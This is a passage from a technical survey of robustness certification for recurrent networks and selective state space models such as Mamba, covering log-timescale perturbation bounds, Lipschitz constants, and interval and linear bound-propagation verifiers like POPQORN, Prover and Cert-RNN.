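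The earlier one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ remembers a single decision instead of accumulating a total. It can hold either sign indefinitely, so it isn't incrementally stable, but its decision on zero frames had a certified radius of 0.194 per frame at every length. Perturbations within that radius can't push the state out of a region where the update is a contraction. A certificate for one input therefore needs contraction only on the states that the permitted perturbations can reach, whereas the conditions on the weights require it for all permitted inputs.

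## State space models whose step size depends on the input

Most sufficient conditions for incremental stability in an LSTM or GRU divide by one minus the largest value of a gate, so they give no guarantee when that gate can come arbitrarily close to 1. The problem is acute in selective state space models such as Mamba, which compute from each frame what fraction of the old state to keep, with no limit below 1 on that fraction. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove that a useful kind of bound can still hold at every sequence length, and measure its size on trained models.

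### One cell

The recurrent part of a Mamba layer splits into many independent scalar recurrences, or cells. A cell has a fixed decay rate $\lambda > 0$ and a state $h_t$. At each step the network computes a timescale $\tau_t > 0$ (usually written $\Delta_t$) and a target $c_t$ from the latest frames, and the cell moves part of the way to the target:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda \tau_t}.$$

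The weight on the target, $1 - a_t$, is called the input weight. With $\lambda = 1$ and a timescale of 0.1, the cell keeps about 90.5 percent of its old state, and the input weight is about 9.5 percent. With a timescale of 3, the cell keeps only about 5 percent of its old state. When the timescale is close to zero, the cell keeps nearly all of its old state and the frame has almost no effect.

As in a GRU, the new state lies between the old state and the target, so if all targets lie between $-M$ and $M$, a state that starts in that range stays there at every length. Bounding $a_t$ and the input term separately gives a much looser limit, about 95 times $M$ on one of Humphries and Midgley's models.

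If two copies of a cell receive the same frames, the difference between their states shrinks by the factor $a_t$ at each step. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves a stability result of this type for the whole Mamba recurrence. The result assumes that the timescales and the other computed quantities keep their original values. A perturbed frame changes those quantities too, so the result alone is not enough for a robustness certificate.

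### Products, and what normalisation does to them

The target is a product, $c_t = B_t u_t/\lambda$, where $u_t$ is the signal entering the cell and $B_t$ is a factor the network also computes from the frames. The cell then multiplies $a_t$ by the old state. After the update, the network multiplies the state by a computed readout factor $C_t$, then multiplies the result by an output gate. By the product rule, a Lipschitz constant for any of these steps requires bounds on the factors.

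Mamba networks normalise each block's input before computing any of these factors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a frame's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. With $d$ entries, a gain of 1 and no offset, every normalised entry has an absolute value of at most $\sqrt{d-1}$, however large the original frame was. For $d = 64$ the limit is 7.94. Applying interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every number, to the next layers then gives a finite $M$ for each cell.

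The entries can't all reach 7.94, because their squares add up to at most 64. Suppose a row of the next layer has 32 weights of 1 and 32 of −1. Limiting each entry separately gives a maximum output of 508, but the limit on the sum of squares lowers this to 64. Humphries and Midgley use the smaller limit, which carries over to $M$.

In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, Pethick (2026) also finds that gated blocks need normalised inputs to have a Lipschitz constant, whereas ordinary feed-forward blocks with ReLU units have one without normalisation.

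### Why an additive bound grows with length

Take a second run with timescales $\tau'_t$, targets $c'_t$ and states $h'_t$, and let $e_t = h_t - h'_t$. Subtracting the two updates gives

$$e_t = a_t e_{t-1} + (1-a_t)(c_t - c'_t) + (a_t - a'_t)(h'_{t-1} - c'_t).$$

The first two terms form a weighted average of the old difference and the difference between the targets, so these two terms alone can't build up. The problem comes from the last term, which multiplies the change in the kept fraction by the distance between a state and a target. That distance can be as large as $2M$.

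Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, prove a bound on the effect of perturbations that grows linearly with sequence length. As Humphries and Midgley explain, the growth comes from measuring the change in the timescale additively. Suppose $|\tau_t - \tau'_t| \le \kappa$ at every step. The slope of $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value, so the last term can add up to $2M\lambda\kappa$ per step. When the timescales are tiny, later steps erase almost none of it. If $\eta$ is the largest difference between the targets, the bound after $T$ steps is

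$$\eta + 2M\lambda\kappa\,T.$$

With $M = \lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, this bound reaches 2 after 1,000 steps, which is the largest possible distance between two states in $[-1, 1]$.

A better proof from the same assumption couldn't remove the growth with the number of steps. Consider two runs that both start at −1 and have every target equal to 1, with a timescale of $10^{-9}$ in the first and 0.001 in the second. The first state barely moves, while the second drifts towards 1. The gap between the states is 0.19 after 100 steps and 1.26 after 1,000, although the timescales never differ by more than 0.001.

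A positive lower bound on the timescale, or floor, stops the error bound from growing indefinitely because every step then erases at least a fixed fraction of the old error. In the example, a floor of 0.01 makes the error bound level off at about 0.2, while a floor of 0.0001 makes it level off at about 20, ten times the largest possible gap. Mamba computes its timescale as $\operatorname{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, which approaches zero as the pre-activation $z$ falls, so its floor depends on how low $z$ can go.

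### Measuring the change on a log scale

The timescales $10^{-9}$ and 0.001 are close in absolute terms but differ by a factor of a million. Humphries and Midgley instead limit the factor between the two timescales to at most $e^\rho$ at each step:

$$|\log \tau_t - \log \tau'_t| \le \rho.$$

Their ratio lemma turns this into a bound on the change in the kept fraction:

$$|a_t - a'_t| \le (e^\rho - 1)(1 - a_t).$$

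The input weight is $1 - e^{-x}$, where $x = \lambda\tau_t$. It starts at zero and rises more and more slowly as $x$ grows, so changing $x$ by 10 percent in either direction changes the weight by at most 10 percent. The kept fraction and the input weight add up to 1, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount.

The difference between the two measures is largest at small timescales. At $x = 0.0001$, increasing $x$ by 10 percent changes the kept fraction by about a tenth of the input weight, while adding 0.01 to $x$ changes it by 99.5 times the input weight.

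With the lemma, the error recursion becomes

$$|e_t| \le a_t\,|e_{t-1}| + (1-a_t)\big[\eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)\big].$$

This has the same form as the update of the state. The new gap is at most a weighted average of the old gap and the fixed number in brackets. Two runs that start from the same state between $-M$ and $M$ therefore satisfy

$$|h_t - h'_t| \le \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

at every length. The theorem requires limits on the second run's targets but no floor on either timescale. A step that erases little of the old error also adds little new error. If the starting states differ, the gap never exceeds the larger of this bound and the starting difference.

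The theorem requires a value for $\rho$. For the softplus timescale, $\log\tau$ never changes faster than $z$, so a change of 0.1 in $z$ gives a $\rho$ of at most 0.1, however small the timescale is. Humphries and Midgley also consider a sigmoid map that keeps the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1. With this map, $\log\tau$ changes at most 1.15 times as fast as $z$.

### A bound of 1.297 and a gap of 0.490

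If $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the targets agree and the timescales differ by a factor of at most 1.65. The bound is then $2(e^{0.5} - 1) \approx 1.297$, which improves on the trivial limit of 2, as it does whenever $\rho$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

Humphries and Midgley construct two runs that come fairly close to it. The targets alternate between 1 and −1. With $\lambda = 1$, one run uses a timescale of 0.0824 when the target is 1 and 0.05 when it is −1, while the other swaps these timescales. The first run gives more weight to the positive targets and the second to the negative ones, so their states drift apart until the gap settles at about 0.4895. With ever smaller timescales, it approaches

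$$2M\tanh(\rho/2) \approx 0.490.$$

No bound that uses only $M$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ can be lower than this, so 1.297 is at most 2.65 times the best possible value. For small $\rho$, the factor approaches 2. A numerical search over sequences of up to 1,000 steps came within 0.01 percent of the constructed limit and never exceeded it. The limit may therefore be the true worst case, but Humphries and Midgley do not prove this.

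Applying the theorem in small steps lowers the upper bound. We can insert $n-1$ runs between the original two, with timescales evenly spaced on the log scale. The states of each neighbouring pair then differ by at most $2M(e^{\rho/n} - 1)$, and the sum of these bounds approaches $2M\rho$ as $n$ grows. In the example, the bound falls from 1.297 to 1. The limiting bound is proportional to $\rho$, so $2M$ is a Lipschitz constant of the state with respect to the log timescales, valid at every length.

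The released Mamba code uses $\lambda\tau_t c_t$ in place of $(1-a_t)c_t$ in its update. The two terms nearly agree when $\lambda\tau_t$ is small. The released term is 5 percent larger when $\lambda\tau_t = 0.1$, but about five times as large when $\lambda\tau_t = 5$. With this update, the bound needs an upper limit on the timescale but still no lower limit. Its factor of 2 becomes 3, and both $M$ and $\eta$ are multiplied by the largest ratio of the released term to the original. The theorem doesn't cover Mamba-3, because its state update uses complex numbers and the new state is no longer a weighted average of this kind.

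### Two models of an order book

Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of order book data for SPY, an exchange-traded fund. Each model uses 100 successive order book updates to predict the price change over the next 100. Both have two Mamba blocks and use the weighted-average update. They differ in the timescale, which the bounded model keeps between 0.001 and 0.1 and the softplus model computes with Mamba's formula. For the softplus model, the smallest lower bound on the timescale that interval arithmetic can guarantee is $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ in the first block and $1.9 \times 10^{-17}$ in the second.

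The table gives bounds on how fast a block's output can change with its normalised input, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In every cell, the additive bounds take the form used by Cao and colleagues, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

| Model and block | Log-scale bound, every length | Additive bound without floor, 5,000 steps | Additive bound with floor, limit for long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
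| Bounded, first | $9.34 \times 10^6$ | $5.04 \times 10^9$ | $2.16 \times 10^8$ |
| Bounded, second | $6.08 \times 10^6$ | $3.27 \times 10^9$ | $1.37 \times 10^8$ |
| Softplus, first | $1.85 \times 10^7$ | $3.59 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.93 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Softplus, second | $1.46 \times 10^7$ | $2.87 \times 10^{11}$ | $4.11 \times 10^{22}$ |

On the bounded model, the additive bound without a floor is smaller than the log-scale bound for about the first 8 steps and larger after that. With a floor, it levels off at 22 to 23 times the log-scale bound. This ratio mainly reflects the chosen range of timescales, because the longest is 100 times the shortest, which limits the log-scale bound's advantage to a factor of 25.8 in each cell. On the softplus model, the additive bound is larger at every length, and the floor is too small to have a visible effect even at 5,000 steps.

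The log-scale bounds are still very large. If a classifier's margin had a Lipschitz constant of 9.34 million, a margin of 1 would certify a radius of only about $10^{-7}$. Humphries and Midgley also bound the two blocks separately and leave out the layers that produce the prediction, so their bounds don't certify the output of a whole model.

With perturbations of size $10^{-6}$, the log-scale bounds were between $3.06 \times 10^5$ and $3.23 \times 10^6$ times the largest rate of change that gradient attacks found. As sequences lengthened from 10 steps to 5,000, the rates found by the attacks grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the additive bound without a floor grew by a factor of at least 445. Part of the growth in the attack rates came from having more positions to search.

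Some of the gap between the bounds and the attacks may be real sensitivity that the attacks missed. The attacks started from four stretches of market data at each length, while the bounds cover every input a block could receive. A block's output could change much faster near an unusual input, just as the one-unit network's gradient was harmless at one input and exploded at another.

### Where the slack arises

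To find where the bounds lose precision, Humphries and Midgley compared the bound after each stage of a block with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. The ratio of the bound to this change grew at every stage, by a factor of 98 to 147 across the output gate and final linear layer together, 18 to 39 across the recurrence, 14 to 29 across the readout, and 4 to 7 when forming the target from $B_t$ and $u_t$. These factors are rough because random perturbations can fall short of the worst case by different amounts at each stage.

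The bound is loose mostly because it assumes that each stage reaches its worst case regardless of the others. The same kind of overestimate occurs in the LSTM with an old cell state of 100, but here it occurs at every stage of the block.

A certificate for one known input can avoid most of this looseness. Running the model on that input gives the actual timescales, states and targets, which a small perturbation can change only slightly. The error recursion then uses the actual distance between the old state and the target instead of $2M$, and the other stages use similarly narrow ranges. For perturbations of up to $10^{-4}$, the resulting bound was at most 12.7 times the attack value.

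Leaving out the log-scale condition changed the bound in this calculation by at most 0.034 percent, because once we know that a timescale is 0.05, a change of up to 0.001 is the same as a change of up to 2 percent. For an ordinary certificate around one input, the bound therefore depends mainly on the narrow ranges. The theorem's advantage is in guarantees for inputs that nobody has seen yet, such as the future of a data stream.

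All these bounds assume exact arithmetic. In the bounded model, with perturbations of size $10^{-6}$, about half of the cells have possible rounding errors from two 32-bit runs that exceed the certified change in the state. In the softplus model, some kept fractions are so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1. The computed update is then not a weighted average, so the theorem doesn't apply.

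### From the normalised input to the raw input

An adversary perturbs the raw frame, so a certificate must also cover the normalisation. The normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so its slope is very large when a frame's entries are almost equal. Implementations keep the slope finite by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance. Pethick uses $\gamma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ as the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant, where $\gamma$ is the gain. This is about 316 for $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

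In the bounded model, Humphries and Midgley found that the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the normalisation's Jacobian was at most 3.9 at inputs that occurred in practice but about 653 at a constant input. A bound that holds for every raw input must use the global constant, which is at least as large as the second figure. Layer normalisation thus bounds the products but can make the final guarantee hundreds of times worse. A certificate around one ordinary frame can use a much smaller constant if its ball stays away from nearly constant frames.

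Pethick avoids the steep region by choosing a much larger $\varepsilon$. For a frame $x$ whose root-mean-square entry is $r$, one option is

$$\frac{g\,x}{\sqrt{g^2 + r^2}},$$

where $g$ is the gain. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the root-mean-square entry of its output always stays below $g$. With $g = 1$, it reduces a frame with $r = 10$ to 0.995 but leaves a frame with $r = 0.1$ almost unchanged. Ordinary normalisation would enlarge the second frame tenfold, and any perturbation along with it.

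### Capping the gates

A designer can also limit how much of the state the network may keep. Pethick analyses the recurrence

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + W_V z_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma(W_a z_t + b),$$

where $z_t$ is the normalised frame, $h_0 = 0$ and the output is $W_O h_t$. Let $R$ be the largest possible $\ell_2$ norm of $z_t$, and suppose that no gate ever exceeds $\bar\alpha < 1$. The state then never exceeds $R\|W_V\|/(1-\bar\alpha)$ in norm. If $r_a$ is the largest $\ell_2$ norm of any row of $W_a$, each gate changes at most $r_a/4$ times as much as the frame. An old error shrinks by at least the factor $\bar\alpha$ per step, so the errors add up to a geometric series and give the Lipschitz constant

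$$\frac{\|W_O\|\,\|W_V\|}{1-\bar\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{R\,r_a}{4(1-\bar\alpha)}\right).$$

The normalisation must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as Pethick's version does. The theorem bounds the joint $\ell_2$ change of all outputs for sequences of any length. The same series gives the same constant for the final output when every frame may move by an equal distance. The per-frame radius therefore doesn't shrink with length, as it did for a recurrent equilibrium network when only its gain was known.

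With $\|W_O\| = \|W_V\| = 1$, $R = 8$ and $r_a = 0.1$, a cap of 0.9 gives a constant of 30, while a cap of 0.99 gives 2,100. A designer can enforce the cap by limiting the offsets and the row norms of $W_a$. The spectral norm of $W_a$ doesn't matter, because each gate multiplies only its own entry of the state. If $W_a$ has a hundred identical rows, its spectral norm is ten times the norm of one row, but the gates don't multiply any entry of the state by a larger factor than a single gate would.

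Pethick extends the proof to models like Mamba, whose write and readout factors depend on the input, provided those factors are bounded and Lipschitz. A cap on the kept fraction is equivalent to a floor on the timescale. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, a cap of 0.99 requires a timescale of at least 0.01005. The constant becomes useless as the floor approaches zero. With a floor of $10^{-21}$, the factor $1/(1-\bar\alpha)$ alone is about $10^{21}$. The proof bounds the input term separately from the kept fraction, so it doesn't account for the smaller input weight at small timescales.

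### Fixing the state matrices

*LipSSM*, the stack of state space models with a preset Lipschitz bound, does not use selection. Its state matrices are fixed after training and are the same for every frame. Within one layer's linear recurrence, the difference between the states of two runs therefore depends only on its previous value and on the difference between their inputs. There is no term like $(a_t - a'_t)(h'_{t-1} - c'_t)$, so the guarantee needs no limit on the state or the frames.

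Multiplying the layers' separate Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound, so each layer instead passes a weighting matrix to the next. The matrix records which directions the layer may amplify, and the next layer must be correspondingly less sensitive to them.

The network was tested on reproducing the system $x_t = \alpha x_{t-1} + u_t$ with output $\tanh(x_t)$, over 100 steps and with a preset bound of 10. Its normalised squared error was 0.0005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.0006 for 0.5 and 0.0031 for 0.9. The best convolutional networks with the same bound had errors of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.43. *LipSSM* took roughly ten times as long to train and to run. The task is a recurrence with fixed coefficients, which suits this design, so the result is only weak evidence about tasks where what a model needs to remember depends on the input.

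### Selection signals that jump

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, study a continuous-time model in which a selection signal sets the matrices of the recurrence and another signal drives the state. They prove that the model is input-to-state stable with respect to the driving signal, under a condition that must hold for every permitted value of the selection signal. The guarantee is the same for all permitted selection signals, including discontinuous ones.

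If two runs have the same selection signal, the model is linear, so the difference between them is itself a run driven by the difference of their inputs, and the stability result bounds it. In Mamba, however, the same frames determine the selection and drive the state. Perturbing a frame changes the selection, and the stability result doesn't bound the difference between runs with different selections.

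Suppose a single cell has $\lambda = 1$, an old state of −1 and a target of 1, and its timescale switches from 0.01 to 1 when the frame crosses a threshold. The new state is about −0.98 on one side of the threshold and 0.26 on the other. Both values lie between −1 and 1, as stability requires, but an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the state by about 1.24. As with a hard gate, no finite Lipschitz constant exists on a ball that contains the threshold.

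Zubić and Scaramuzza also turned their theory into a training penalty and tested it on seven forecasting datasets. The penalty reduced violations of a sampled stability condition in the Mamba recurrence by about 92 percent and raised the error on clean data by less than 0.018 percent, but it didn't improve forecasts when the inputs contained noise, spikes or missing stretches. They describe the condition as a local check on the recurrence, which doesn't certify the full network with its normalisation and residual connections.

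## Enclosing gradients and outputs over a small ball of sequences

Humphries and Midgley's bound around one known input was much tighter than their bound for all inputs, because the gates and states vary little within a small ball. Two approaches also use a small ball to give proved certificates for RNNs and LSTMs. One encloses the gradient. It finds ranges that contain every derivative of the margin anywhere in the ball, and the largest gradient norm these ranges allow is a local Lipschitz constant. The other encloses the scores and checks that the predicted class always has the highest one, which requires no Lipschitz constant.

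### From pre-activation ranges to slope ranges

Enclosing the gradient takes three steps:

1. Bound every pre-activation over the whole ball.
2. Turn each range of pre-activations into a range of slopes. If the input to a tanh stays between 0.5 and 1.2, its slope stays between 0.305 and 0.786. If the range contains 0, the largest slope is 1.
3. Multiply the slope ranges by the weights and by one another, from the output back to the input. This is backpropagation with ranges in place of single numbers.

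Suppose the derivative of the margin is $3s_1 - 2s_2$, where over the ball the slope $s_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and the slope $s_2$ between 0.5 and 0.9. The derivative then lies between $1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$ and $1.8 - 1.0 = 0.8$, so 0.8 is a Lipschitz constant on the ball. Setting both slopes to 1 and ignoring the signs would give a constant of 5. Unlike a sampled maximum, 0.8 is guaranteed to be an upper bound because the slope ranges cover every point of the ball.

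ReLU units have no derivative at zero, so these methods use Clarke's generalised gradient. At a kink, it contains the limits of gradients at nearby differentiable points and everything between those limits. For $\max(0, x)$, it is 0 to the left of zero, 1 to the right, and the interval $[0, 1]$ at zero. A ReLU whose pre-activation may change sign is therefore assigned the slope range $[0, 1]$.

Picking a single slope for ReLU at zero would be unsafe. The function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that assigns slope 0 to every ReLU at zero returns a derivative of 0 at $x = 0$. The Clarke rules give the interval $[0, 2]$, which is too wide but contains the true slope.

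### Gradient bounds for feed-forward networks

*RecurJac* (2018) recursively computes upper and lower bounds on each entry of a network's Jacobian in polynomial time. Shi, Wang and colleagues show in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) that *RecurJac* is a special case of their method and gives looser bounds.

The difference lies in how the methods multiply ranges. Let $J$ be the derivative of the margin with respect to a ReLU's output, known to lie between −1 and 3, and let the ReLU's slope $s$ be anywhere from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic records only that $sJ$ lies between −1 and 3. Straight lines keep the connection with $J$:

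$$\frac{J - 3}{4} \;\le\; sJ \;\le\; \frac{3(J + 1)}{4}.$$

When $J = -1$, the upper line gives 0 instead of 3. Since $J$ depends on later layers, terms that share those layers can still cancel. On tiny networks, this method gave constants comparable to exact ones, and it also handled convolutional networks that were too large for earlier methods.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use local slope ranges in a semidefinite program like the one in RNN-SDP. If a unit's slope lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, changes $\Delta a$ in its input and $\Delta h$ in its output satisfy

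$$(\Delta h - \alpha\,\Delta a)(\beta\,\Delta a - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

RNN-SDP uses this inequality for tanh, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A narrower slope range rules out more combinations and so allows a smaller constant. For example, tanh has slopes between 0.086 and 0.36 when its input stays between 1.1 and 1.9.

Their method splits the large program into one small problem per layer and passes a matrix from each layer to the next, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. As the input region shrinks, the resulting constant approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre. Hamelbeck and Schiffer gained only 1.1 percent from local slopes, but they let the inputs range from −1 to 1, a much larger region than a typical certificate's ball.

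The method covers feed-forward networks and the $\ell_2$ norm. An unrolled vanilla RNN could in principle take the required form if extra units carried the later frames forward unchanged. The products in an LSTM would need new inequalities, because a slope range describes a function of one variable.

### Interval gradients for recurrent networks

Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023), in *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks*, enclose the Clarke gradient of a recurrent network with intervals. To find the gradient's largest norm, they bisect the input region into smaller and smaller boxes and compute an enclosure on each. The largest upper bound on the norm over all the boxes is a valid Lipschitz constant at every stage, and it can only tighten as the boxes shrink. The search also shows where the network is least robust.

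Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) developed the theory for feed-forward networks in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their program uses arbitrary-precision interval arithmetic, so the ranges it computes also cover rounding errors.

Bisection takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every input once produces 1,024 boxes for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20. A good search splits only the boxes that matter, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer see the method as most valuable for short sequences with few numbers per frame. They also note that it assumes a fixed starting state. The reported experiments use vanilla RNNs, so they don't test the products in an LSTM.

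### Two steps of an LSTM with intervals

Interval arithmetic treats every number as independent of every other. In an LSTM this is costly, because the same frame enters all the gates.

Take a one-unit LSTM with input gate $i_t = \sigma(x_t)$ and forget gate $f_t = \sigma(-x_t)$, which always add up to 1. Fix the candidate at 0.8 and start the cell state at 0.8. The update is then

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + 0.8\,i_t,$$

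so the cell state stays at exactly 0.8 whatever the frames are. Its true Lipschitz constant is zero.

Now let each frame vary between −0.405 and 0.405, which keeps both gates between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic allows both gates to be 0.4 at once, or both to be 0.6:

- After one step, the cell state appears to lie between $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.32 = 0.64$ and $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.48 = 0.96$.
- After two steps, it appears to lie between $0.4 \times 0.64 + 0.32 = 0.576$ and $0.6 \times 0.96 + 0.48 = 1.056$.

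Suppose the output gate is fixed at 0.5 and the decision holds as long as the hidden state exceeds 0.27. The interval bound can prove that the decision holds after one step but cannot prove it after two, even though the hidden state stays at 0.332.

The gradient has the same problem. The derivative of $c_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is the difference of two equal terms, so it is zero. Both sigmoid slopes lie between 0.24 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and bounds the derivative between −0.008 and 0.008. The second step uses the wider range for $c_1$, which gives a bound of 0.048 on the absolute value of the derivative of $c_2$ with respect to $x_2$. Adding $0.6 \times 0.008$ for the first frame gives a per-frame constant of 0.0528, more than six times the one-step value.

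In this example the cell range settles at 0.533 to 1.2. If the gates can vary from 0.1 to 0.9, its upper end rises towards 7.2, although the true value is still 0.8.

Bisection helps because the gates vary less on smaller boxes. Splitting the first frame's range at zero halves the width of the enclosure for $c_1$, from 0.32 to 0.16. But splitting every frame once produces $2^T$ boxes for $T$ frames. In a trained LSTM, the previous hidden state is also an input to all four gate and candidate calculations, so the signals multiplied at a late step all depend on every earlier frame.

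### POPQORN: lines, planes and back-substitution

*POPQORN*, the method of Ko and colleagues, avoids much of this loss by enclosing signals between linear functions of other signals. For a tanh whose input $v$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$0.762\,v \;\le\; \tanh(v) \;\le\; 0.762\,v + 0.082.$$

For example, bounding $\tanh(v) - 0.7v$ on the same range with a separate interval for each term gives −0.7 to 0.762. Substituting the lines first gives 0 to 0.144, close to the true range of 0 to 0.117.

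LSTMs also need bounds for $\sigma(v)\,z$, a gate multiplying a cell state, and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, a gate multiplying a squashed signal. Ko and colleagues enclose each product between two planes, linear functions of $v$ and $z$ that they find by gradient descent.

A plain product shows the advantage of planes. If a gate value $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a cell value $q$ between 3 and 5, then

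$$3p + 0.4q - 1.2 \;\le\; pq \;\le\; 3p + 0.6q - 1.8.$$

These planes are at most 0.4 apart, whereas the interval for $pq$ runs from 1.2 to 3. *POPQORN* fits its planes to the sigmoid's input $v$ instead of the gate value, so it approximates the sigmoid and the product together.

Back-substitution starts from a class score, which is a linear function of the last hidden state. For a lower bound, the method replaces each hidden value by its lower line or plane if its coefficient is positive, and by the upper one if it is negative. The result is linear in the last frame and the previous state. Repeating this for each earlier step leaves a linear function of the frames alone:

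$$f_c(x) \;\ge\; d + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \cdot x_t \;\ge\; d + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \cdot \hat{x}_t - \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|A_t\|_q.$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ are the original frames, each of which may move by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, and $\ell_q$ is the dual norm. The constant $d$ includes the fixed starting state. The last term resembles the sum of per-frame Lipschitz constants, but $A_t$ and $d$ come from a linear bound on the score and depend on $\varepsilon$.

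A similar calculation gives an upper bound for each rival class. If the lower bound of the predicted class exceeds all of these upper bounds, the decision is safe. A binary search then raises $\varepsilon$ after a success and lowers it after a failure, and returns the largest radius at which the check succeeded.

As with Lipschitz constants, bounding the difference between two scores directly can certify a much larger radius than bounding each score separately.

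### What POPQORN assumes, and its certified radii

Lines and planes can enclose these functions usefully only if the functions' inputs have known ranges, so *POPQORN* needs bounded intervals for every pre-activation and cell state. It gets them by applying the same procedure to each step in turn, treating the quantity it needs to bound as the output. For bounded inputs, these intervals exist at any fixed sequence length, even if the network isn't contracting. But they may widen as the sequence gets longer, and a certificate for 14 frames no longer applies if a 15th is added.

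Wider intervals also make the lines less accurate. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with tanh on the ranges 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. Doubling the range more than triples the vertical gap between parallel lines, from 0.082 to 0.28. In a recurrent network, this larger gap widens the ranges at the next step.

Ko and colleagues reported these averages in 2019 for networks with 32 hidden units that classify handwritten digits, with distances in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

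| Network | Time steps | Certified radius | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 |
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The rows are easier to compare in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because limiting each pixel's change to 0.01 allows the same altered images whether the network receives an image in 4 pieces or 14. As the number of steps increases from 4 to 14, the certified radius falls by more than half in both kinds of network, while the attack size rises slightly. The ratio of attack size to certified radius grows from about 13 to more than 30. Most of the fall in certified radius therefore probably comes from looser bounds, although the attacks may also have become weaker on longer sequences.

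Certifying 1,000 inputs on a server with 16 Tesla K80 GPUs took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14, so running time grew faster than the number of frames. The remaining experiments took about 10 hours on a single GPU.

### Prover: cheaper planes, chosen for the final margin

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced gradient descent with a small linear program for finding each plane. Their verifier, Prover, samples 100 points on the product's surface and solves for the plane that lies closest below them. This plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, so Prover finds its greatest height above the surface over the whole rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount.

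This correction is exact because the worst point must be a corner of the rectangle or a point where a derivative vanishes on an edge or in the interior. Ryou and colleagues derive equations for all such points. Sampling affects how tight the plane is, but the correction makes the plane valid for any samples.

The tightest plane for one product doesn't always give the best bound on the final margin. In a ReLU example, suppose the margin is $\max(0,x) - 0.5x + 0.2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1.5. Both 0 and $x$ are valid lower lines for the ReLU, and $x$ leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. The line $x$ gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin, and the line 0 gives −0.55. Their average, $0.5x$, cancels the second term and proves that the margin is at least 0.2.

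Prover computes five planes for each bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and one from samples of each of the four triangles formed by its diagonals. It makes every plane valid on the whole rectangle, then uses gradient descent to choose a weighted average of the planes to maximize the final margin. Any weighted average of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so a poor choice of weights can weaken the certificate but not invalidate it.

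On an LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units, Prover took 65 seconds per image to certify a change to the first frame using single planes, and 348 seconds using averages. *POPQORN* took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than *POPQORN* on every frame. The comparison used only ten images because *POPQORN* was slow.

When all frames could change by 0.01, Prover certified 91 percent of correctly classified images on an LSTM with 4 frames, but only 63 percent on one with 7. Averaging mattered more in networks with several LSTM layers. With three layers and 4 frames, it raised the certified share from 65 to 95 percent.

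Prover also handled speech, including the steps that turn a raw signal into frames. On a spoken-digit classifier whose inputs averaged 14.7 frames, the version with single planes certified 70 percent of recordings against changes whose peak was one ten-thousandth of the signal's peak. Using plain intervals for the squares and logarithms before the LSTM lowered this to 20 percent, because the bounds lost too much precision before the first recurrent step.

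### Cert-RNN and zonotopes

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) encloses signals in zonotopes. A zonotope represents each signal as a central value plus multiples of shared error variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. Two signals that depend on the same input share an error variable, so their changes can cancel. Every nonlinear operation adds a new error variable for the gap between the two parallel lines or planes that bound it.

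In the LSTM whose cell state never leaves 0.8, parallel lines around the sigmoid give

$$i_1 = 0.5 + 0.247\,x_1 \pm 0.0006, \qquad f_1 = 0.5 - 0.247\,x_1 \pm 0.0006.$$

Adding the two gates cancels the terms in $x_1$. The cell state then lies within 0.001 of 0.8, whereas plain intervals allowed a deviation of 0.16.

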